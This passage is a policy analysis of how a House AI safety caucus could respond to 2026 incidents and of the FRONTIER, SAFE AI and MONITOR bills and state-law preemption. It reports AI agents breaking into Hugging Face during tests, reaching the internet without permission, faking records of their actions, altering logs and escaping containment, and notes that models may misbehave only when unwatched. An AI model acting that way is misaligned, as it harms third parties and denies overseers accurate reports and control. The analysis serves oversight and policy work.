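The caucus could have acted on 16 July without knowing who was responsible for the attack, because Hugging Face had already found a problem of interest to lawmakers. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety guardrails blocked them because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM‑5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. At a briefing that week, members could have asked whether AI companies should give verified defenders faster access to their models. OpenAI would probably not have attended, since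 nobody outside the company had connected it to the attack, and OpenAI itself made the connection only on 20 July.

After 21 July the caucus would have known whom to invite, but OpenAI may not have had much to add. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, and a day later the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Members might have learned a little more in private. The caucus might have done better to invite OpenAI's competitors and ask whether their models had done anything similar. Anthropic voluntarily started looking on 23 July and urged other developers to do the same. An invitation from 29 members of Congress could have given the rest a reason to check quickly.

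Rapid briefings can also be incomplete or wrong. Members briefed at the end of July would have heard Anthropic's first explanation, which the company later partly withdrew, and would not have known that OpenAI's trouble began in May. The caucus would have needed a second briefing after 26 August, and perhaps a third in September. The House usually leaves Washington for most of August, so the second briefing would have reached mostly staff, though this is a minor problem because staff do much of the drafting.

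Government officials are the guests least certain to attend. The obvious ones to invite would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, and from the agencies that deal with cyberattacks. These officials answer to the president, and a caucus cannot make them come.

The policy responses would also have depended on the date. The July disclosures pointed towards a duty to report incidents and better access for defenders. The August reports made a stronger case for rules on testing inside companies, because OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to those tests. All the incidents happened during testing, so a law that covered only the public use of AI products would not have applied to them.

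### Reliance on voluntary disclosure

Casar's correspondence with the two companies is a fair guide to what the caucus could have obtained by asking. Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline, and OpenAI a week later. Neither released the logs as he had asked. On 2 September Casar told both that their answers were insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed the questions that he thought OpenAI had not answered, including:

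- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, as some reports claimed
- how it had classified the models under its own safety framework before testing them
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident.

In a separate letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often its models had acted outside their limits in the past year, or whether it had reported those incidents to any government body.

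Casar wants to pause advanced AI development, so he is not a neutral judge of these replies. Companies can also have good reasons to withhold logs, which may contain a victim's data or show others how to repeat an attack. Anthropic said it was holding back most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. But that reason does not apply to questions such as whether a company informed the government. A committee with subpoena power could have insisted on an answer.

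The companies did disclose a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI published extracts from its agents' reasoning, and Anthropic released the transcript of the case that worried it most. Both brought in METR, an independent group that tests models or audits developers' safety practices. But Casar noted that OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days of supervised access and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not look into the first signs in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

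The plan is weakest at its first step, because the caucus can respond only to incidents it hears about. Hugging Face caught its intruder and went public, so OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent once it had traced the attack. The organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents from the public, at least for a while. A company with weaker principles or more to lose might do that, and the caucus would have no reason to call a briefing. Sometimes even the developer does not know about an incident until months later, as with Anthropic's earliest case, which dates from January and came to light in August.

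### Existing duties to report an incident

Federal law has no general requirement for AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would create one. Listed companies must already disclose cyberattacks that are material to investors, and a 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. These duties apply mainly to the organisation that is attacked, and would not clearly oblige a developer to report an attack carried out by its own model.

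California has gone further with SB 53, its law on frontier models, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters (2025) reports that the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and that the law also protects employees who raise concerns. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025).

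The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk coming to pass
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

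A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the July breach, and no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. Deception is the only category the breach might fit. According to Casar, investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", as quoted in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), and a company's lawyers could dispute whether it does.

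If the law did apply, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report the breach, counting from the day it traced it. The breach had been public for two weeks by then. Counting from late May would put the deadline in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its security leaders did not yet understand what had happened. The report can be brief. Goodwin lists its contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

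None of this would have reached the caucus directly, because the reports go to a state agency. From January 2027, that agency is to send California's legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, is due to take effect the same month. Members of Congress would still need a federal reporting requirement, or an arrangement with the states, to learn promptly of an incident that a company had not made public.

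### Informal briefings and hearings

Informal briefings can still be useful because a caucus can arrange a video call for the next day. House rules normally require a committee to give a week's public notice of a hearing, and witnesses then prepare written testimony, usually with lawyers. A company in the middle of an investigation has strong reasons to delay its appearance, and it will be careful about what it says in public.

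AI companies also seem willing to attend. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic privately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their latest models and the implications for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it had held several such briefings with House and Senate committees in a week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

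But those examples also show that committees can hold informal briefings themselves, and a company may take an invitation more seriously if a subpoena could follow. Ogles and Ramirez asked for their briefing ten days after OpenAI's disclosure. The caucus could be a little quicker, but its main advantage is a wider audience. A briefing for a cybersecurity subcommittee is of little use to members outside it, such as Nathaniel Moran. The caucus could put him in the same meeting as Obernolte from Energy and Commerce and Zoe Lofgren from Science, so that both parties heard the same account. If the company then refused to answer an important question, Lofgren could take it back to her committee.

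## The bills that caucus members have written

By early December 2026 the caucus had not publicly endorsed any bill, though its launch statement promised support for bipartisan AI safety legislation. Individual caucus members wrote the two main House proposals. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would mostly require developers to disclose their risks and have outsiders check how they manage them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside the companies and let officials block the release of a dangerous model.

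LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six original sponsors, three from each party. Four of them later joined the caucus: Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. All three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act (Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) are in the caucus, and Beyer is a co-chair. The other two co-chairs, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, were not original sponsors of either bill, though Moran has his own narrower bill on reporting.

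On 19 November, the day of the caucus launch, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of their own bill. Jacobs' office announced the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which does not mention the caucus. The SAFE AI Act is the obvious first candidate for the caucus's endorsement, since a co-chair helped write it and it has a Republican sponsor. But it is also the most demanding of the House proposals, so some of the caucus's other Republicans may be slow to support it.

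### The FRONTIER Act and its three sizes of developer

H.R. 9925 is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Speaker referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. All four caucus members who sponsor the bill sit on at least one of those committees.

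*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

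What a developer owes then depends on its size, and the duties add up from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above the 10²⁶ line | Transparency reports on models; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; an entry in a public federal register |
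| Very large frontier developer | The same test at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent evaluator |

The framework is a company's own account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The yearly audit checks whether the company has followed it, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by doing the little it had promised. The top tier faces a stricter check, in which a licensed evaluator must judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Canary analysis estimates that about five companies are big enough to need this evaluation.

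The sponsors meant the bill to be narrow. Scott Franklin of Florida, one of its Republican sponsors, said that it leaves out "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem" so that they can build technology without federal red tape (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Obernolte gave a similar reason. This is probably the bill's best selling point for Republicans, because nearly every AI company in the country would have no obligations under it.

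The June draft covered only companies with substantial revenue, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without having any obligations under it. The Canary analysis gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. The July bill closes most of that gap because its bottom tier has no revenue test. But a company must meet both a revenue test and a spending test to fall in the middle tier, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would still be exempt from the framework, the audit and the register.

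The thresholds can also be raised but not lowered. The Under Secretary in charge could raise them by rule, with a review at least every two years and at least 180 days' notice of any change, according to PolicyRisk. The Canary Institute instead wants the power to lower the computing threshold. It has a point, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a model just under the threshold could be as dangerous as an older one above it.

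### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The June draft allowed 15 days. Four kinds of event count as incidents, and three of them require no harm to anyone:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception
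- the developer loses control of a model.

The new wording on loss of control is broader than California's SB 53, which requires a death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, written by a non-lawyer, interprets it to mean that companies must report to the federal government within three days if any model breaks out of its test environment. The paper calls for Congress to define "loss of control" explicitly so that companies cannot argue for a narrower reading.

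Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. State attorneys general could sign up to receive reports. They and the US Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The reports could contain little detail. The bill requires them to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and leaves any other requirements to later regulations. It gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or compel testimony, so answering officials' follow-up questions would be voluntary.

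The bill's most novel provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or use inside the company after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The company gets a quick hearing at which the government bears the burden of proof, and the Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

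A catastrophic risk here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. So the government would hear about many events it could do nothing about, and it might also fail to act on the serious ones. Licensed evaluators must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but only the largest developers have such evaluators. Other developers' incident reports go to the Under Secretary, and nobody has a duty to pass them on or act on them. The Under Secretary would serve at the pleasure of the Secretary, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the job.

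### Trahan's revision

Within weeks, some sponsors wanted changes to the FRONTIER Act. In August, Subramanyam pushed to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer has put it. He also hoped a committee would take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The version that Trahan released on 19 November goes much further than the July text. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and guarantee evaluators access to the companies they assess. The government could impose civil penalties and issue corrective orders, which require a developer to fix a problem. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents.

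Corrective orders matter most for moderately serious events. Under the July bill, the government can shut down a model when a catastrophe is imminent, but it has few options against a company that has sloppy test environments and has been lucky so far. An order to fix those environments would be more proportionate than a shutdown, and officials would probably use it more often.

Near-miss reports could show the government a problem before it causes damage. The July bill would arguably require no report if a model tried to leave its test environment and a firewall stopped it, because the developer never lost control. Near misses are also the easiest events for a company to overlook. In aviation, people who promptly report their own near misses usually avoid discipline, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, so regulators hear about far more of them. If an AI developer's report can lead to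 a penalty, its lawyers will have a reason to define near misses narrowly.

The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the current proposals. Unlike parts of the July text, it would not override stronger state laws.

There are currently two FRONTIER Acts. Obernolte remains the lead sponsor of the July bill, which has three Republican sponsors, but he has not joined the revision, which has none. If he joins it, the caucus will have a second bipartisan bill to consider. Otherwise, caucus members will have to choose between two bills written by their own colleagues.

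### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act is based on a different view of who should do the checking. Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The outline that she, Maloy and Beyer released shares much with the FRONTIER Act, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, which republishes congressional press releases.

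Its most distinctive provision would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them internally or publicly. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, relies on private organisations that the developer hires. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business, but the government would have to find people with the right skills and pay them enough to stay.

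Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is for imminent disasters. Safety standards apply earlier and more routinely, because a model can fail to meet them before anyone is in danger.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, for example, but under the draft that would not free it from responsibility for the damage. Liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent such events, even where no official had thought to write a rule.

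The draft's boldest provisions address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the oversight clause would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

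CAISI might ask a company to say in advance how much more capable its next model will be, and to stop and consult if the model exceeds that prediction. Limits on computing power would be simpler to check, because people can count chips and hours. Limits on capability are more closely tied to the danger, but they require a measure that the company and the government both accept, and a developer could train a model to score badly on it. The draft would leave CAISI to resolve these problems.

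Maloy's support is notable because the draft gives a federal agency so much power. She said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill gives them clear rules and has outsiders check their work. She also stressed that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts and working with the committees of jurisdiction, so the text may well change before they introduce it.

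Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. The main exception is the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which would be available almost at once.

### One failed test under both bills

An example shows how the bills differ in practice. Suppose one of the largest developers is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, staff discover that the model has left its test environment and reached the open internet. They cut the connection within the hour, and nobody outside the company has suffered any damage.

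Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, only the company would know on Monday. If the 72 hours run from the discovery, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report. The Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who had signed up would then learn the date, why the event counted as an incident, and that it happened during internal use. The company's licensed evaluator might find out sooner, since it assesses the company continuously, but it would have to alert the Commerce Department only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk.

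The Secretary of Commerce could then, perhaps by Friday, suspend the model for 45 days, but only after finding that it posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. A final order could extend the suspension by another 90 days, after which the Secretary would need a fresh finding. The model was online for less than an hour and harmed nobody, so the most likely result is a short report in a government file, after which the company would decide whether to continue.

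Trahan's revision would expand the government's role by letting the evaluator insist on access and letting the Commerce Department order the company to repair its test environment.

Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would already be working at the company. They could learn of the escape on Monday morning, and might have been running the test themselves. The company could not use the model internally or release it publicly until it met the government's standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Nobody would need to show that a catastrophe was imminent. If the model had broken into another company's network during its hour online, that company could also seek compensation.

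The rule about testing before internal use would not have prevented the escape or the July incidents, because they all happened during tests. On-site evaluators would help mainly by noticing such incidents quickly and making it hard for the company to keep quiet about them.

If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, most duties would begin on 1 January 2029. If the model escaped before then, the Secretary could halt it but would probably have no evaluators at the company and no mandatory report. The government would depend on the company to disclose the escape voluntarily, as it does now.

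A smaller developer in the FRONTIER Act's bottom tier would have to file the same report by Thursday, but it would have no licensed evaluator and no framework to audit. The Secretary's emergency power would still cover the company.

### Schiff's bill and the case for a licence

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced a third proposal, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. As a senator he cannot join the House caucus, but his bill is included here because it goes furthest on model releases. Developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

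Schiff had been moving in this direction for some months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised an industry suggestion that truly independent monitors work within AI companies, and argued that a law should require all AI companies to have them.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
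| Stage | Introduced in the House, 23 July | Released 19 November | Discussion draft, 2 December | Announced in the Senate, 3 December |
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) |
| Who evaluates | Independent evaluators, licensed for the largest developers | Independent evaluators with guaranteed access | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent evaluators |
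| What a release requires | A published transparency report | No binding federal safety standard | Meeting government safety standards | Government approval |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency order for an imminent catastrophic risk | Corrective orders; power to block dangerous models | Power to block release; emergency halting orders | Refusal of approval |

A licence differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act an unapproved model stays off the market, so a slow or understaffed office would delay releases. If the same office had only a power to block, it would let models through. Developers will therefore object more strongly to a licence, while people who worry about loss of control may prefer it because the company has to make its case before release. The SAFE draft is between the two, since it requires models to meet a standard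 but leaves the Secretary to decide whether to stop one.

All three current proposals (Schiff's, the SAFE draft and Trahan's revision) would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. These similarities could make the proposals easier to combine later.

### Objections to the House bills

One could object that the SAFE draft would effectively end open-weight releases, even without a clause forbidding them. In these releases, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. The developer cannot recall the weights afterward, and an order to halt the model affects only the copies on the developer's own computers. If the developer is also liable for unintended actions by copies that strangers run, publishing the weights carries a risk with no clear limit, so a careful company would keep them private.

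An American law would have a real drawback. Hugging Face's staff fell back on a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July break-in. The law would not stop Chinese developers from publishing more such models, and it might leave American defenders and researchers relying on them even more.

The objection has two reasonable replies. The draft is about frontier models, so developers of smaller open models should be largely unaffected. And if a frontier model is dangerous, a test before release is especially valuable when the release cannot be undone. The objection is strongest against the liability provision, where the outcome depends on how the final text treats a model that somebody else has modified. Congress could limit a developer's liability to the model as published, or to dangers that a competent test would have found. Either limit would preserve much of the incentive while leaving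 open releases possible.

Critics of the original FRONTIER Act made the opposite complaint, that it was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, ARI, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, asking that any federal law include mandatory standards set by "the government, not AI companies" and independent evaluations before both internal and public use (ARI, 2026). The July bill falls short of the first request because each company writes its own framework.

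Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because Congress would not write detailed technical standards into a statute that would soon be out of date. Licensed evaluators would instead judge whether a company's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and they could adjust their expectations as models change.

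This answers the criticism that companies would evaluate themselves, at least for the largest ones. It is less convincing about who can act on an evaluation, because even if an evaluator finds a framework inadequate, the July bill lets the government intervene directly only when catastrophe is imminent. The evaluator also may not be independent, since the developer chooses and pays it. The sponsors seem to have foreseen this problem, since they would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, report each year on whether evaluators remain independent of the industry.

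*Congress moves at tech pace* offers a different defence of a law that mainly produces information. Today's models cheat and make little effort to hide it, but developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so over time they may end up with models that misbehave less visibly. On this view, mandatory reports are most useful now, while the warning signs are easy to see. The analysis also points out a risk in requiring them. A company that must report every escape will want fewer escapes. It can get them from a model that has stopped trying to escape or from one that tries only when nobody is watching, and its reports would look the same in either case.

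The same analysis criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's industry-wide whistleblower protection. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but an employee could still be fired for warning the government. The Canary Institute would also like an investigator with a firm basis in law, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can issue subpoenas. It cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 without a statute. The board investigated a major intrusion into Microsoft's systems, but the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was working on another case. Trahan's revision would partly address the problem by improving evaluators' access.

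The last objection is to the SAFE draft's 18-month delay, which Hashim and colleagues, who otherwise admire the bill, call its biggest problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If it did, and Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the bill's limits on automated research would start more than a year after the event they are supposed to control. Clark's forecast may well be wrong, but a law about the speed of AI development should allow for the possibility of fast development.

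Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would have to hire evaluators, agree on standards and give companies time to comply. Rules written in a hurry are also easier to challenge in court. Beyer said that Congress should act swiftly and "get it right". Officials could use the emergency power to halt a model in the meantime, but they would still need to know that something had gone wrong.

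Some provisions need less preparation than others. Incident reporting requires a form and staff to read the reports. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, and large developers already have procedures for reporting under that law. Congress could start incident reporting within a few months and leave the standards and the on-site evaluators for later. This would also make the emergency power more useful, and the sponsors could make the change before they introduce the bill.

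### Anthropic's alternative

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies Anthropic had advocated since June, calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

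The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would check companies and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

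These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is slower. Commerce would have to petition a federal court for an order suspending a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

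Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves without holding a licence or meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and the draft would also override some state laws, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic seeking protection from the government after an erratic administration had singled it out.

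Judicial review can still be a good idea despite that motive. A court can stop an official from using a safety law to punish a company for other reasons, and the FRONTIER Act has a hearing and a burden of proof for much the same purpose. The difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend the model first and defend the decision afterwards, which makes more sense when the risk is by definition imminent.

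Hashim also praised the draft for including ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research, and he thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security. Members could adopt those parts without the rest.

Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

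## State AI laws: the dispute over federal preemption

The bills written by caucus members differ sharply over what should happen to state law. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers passed another shortly before the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June. Congress could displace all three through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, one clause in a federal bill is enough, and Congress can decide how much it covers and how long it lasts.

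### One reporting duty under different federal laws

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If a company in San Francisco discovered on 1 March 2028 that one of its models had deceived staff to get around monitoring, and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, it would have to report by 16 March. The table shows how a federal law could change that.

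| What Congress has enacted | What the company must do | Can California tighten its rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Report to California by 16 March | Yes |
| A full override with no federal rule | Nothing | No |
| A full override with a federal 72-hour rule | Report to the Commerce Department by 4 March | No |
| A three-year freeze, signed on 1 July 2027 | Meet any federal duty, but owe California nothing | Not until 1 July 2030 |
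| A federal floor with a 72-hour deadline | Report to the Commerce Department by 4 March and to California by 16 March | Yes |

SB 53 would remain California law under an override or a freeze, but the state could not enforce it. California could enforce the law again when a freeze expired, unless Congress had extended the freeze, and companies would have three years to lobby for an extension.

A federal floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules. Its obvious drawback is duplicate paperwork, but California's SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If the office did so, the company in the example could file once, with the Commerce Department.

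### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws through their 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific rules for ten years without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, Republicans considered attaching a similar measure to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members try to add proposals that might fail on their own.

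A president cannot cancel a state law, so President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 put pressure on the states instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Two weeks earlier, after press reports of a draft, 81 House Democrats had objected to most of this in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). They called it an attempt to "weaponize preemption doctrine and federal funding streams".

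The order also asked White House officials to recommend that Congress pass a law overriding conflicting state rules. The officials could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so they did not protect a state's child-safety law from a lawsuit or a funding threat. None of them would cover SB 53's reporting duty.

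The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, children and consumer protection, as well as control over zoning and over their own use of AI in areas such as policing and schools. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the aim was to have a bill on the president's desk in 2026, Axios reported.

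Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then tried to write a version that both parties could accept. Their Great American AI Act draft, released on 4 June, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) divided the affected state laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by making their main requirements national. It would "preempt" California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.

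The draft itself made no such distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out, and readers disagreed about its effect. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace all three frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that they would survive. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, since all three laws regulate developers. For the San Francisco company, both "federalize" and "preempt" would have meant that California could no longer enforce its own deadline, but federalizing would have replaced that deadline with a similar federal duty.

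In July the sponsors narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would not affect general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, or states' own purchasing. AB 2013 and the watermarking rule would probably survive, because neither is about catastrophic risk.

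The word "new" makes the clause's effect on existing laws unclear. Read literally, the clause would leave SB 53's existing deadline in place and only stop California from adding to it. But the summary also names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace them. The July bill is narrower than the June draft but may last longer, because the summary gives no end date for the clause, while the June freeze would have lapsed after three years.

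Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI Act draft both leave stricter state laws in force. The full text of Trahan's bill will be released later, according to the Targeted News Service notice of her release. The exact wording will matter because a court will have to decide whether a state rule counts as "stricter" if it is tougher in one respect and looser in another.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave in force |
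|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | Most AI-specific rules, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like other technology |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, and other AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | General laws on fraud, children and consumers; zoning; a state's own use of AI |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Laws on the use of AI; general laws; product liability and other common-law claims |
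| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | General laws; laws on the use of AI; protections for minors; state purchasing |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state laws; the company has promised to rewrite the clause | Unclear until the rewrite |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act draft and MONITOR Act, November–December 2026 | No stricter state laws | Stricter state laws |

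### The case for one national standard

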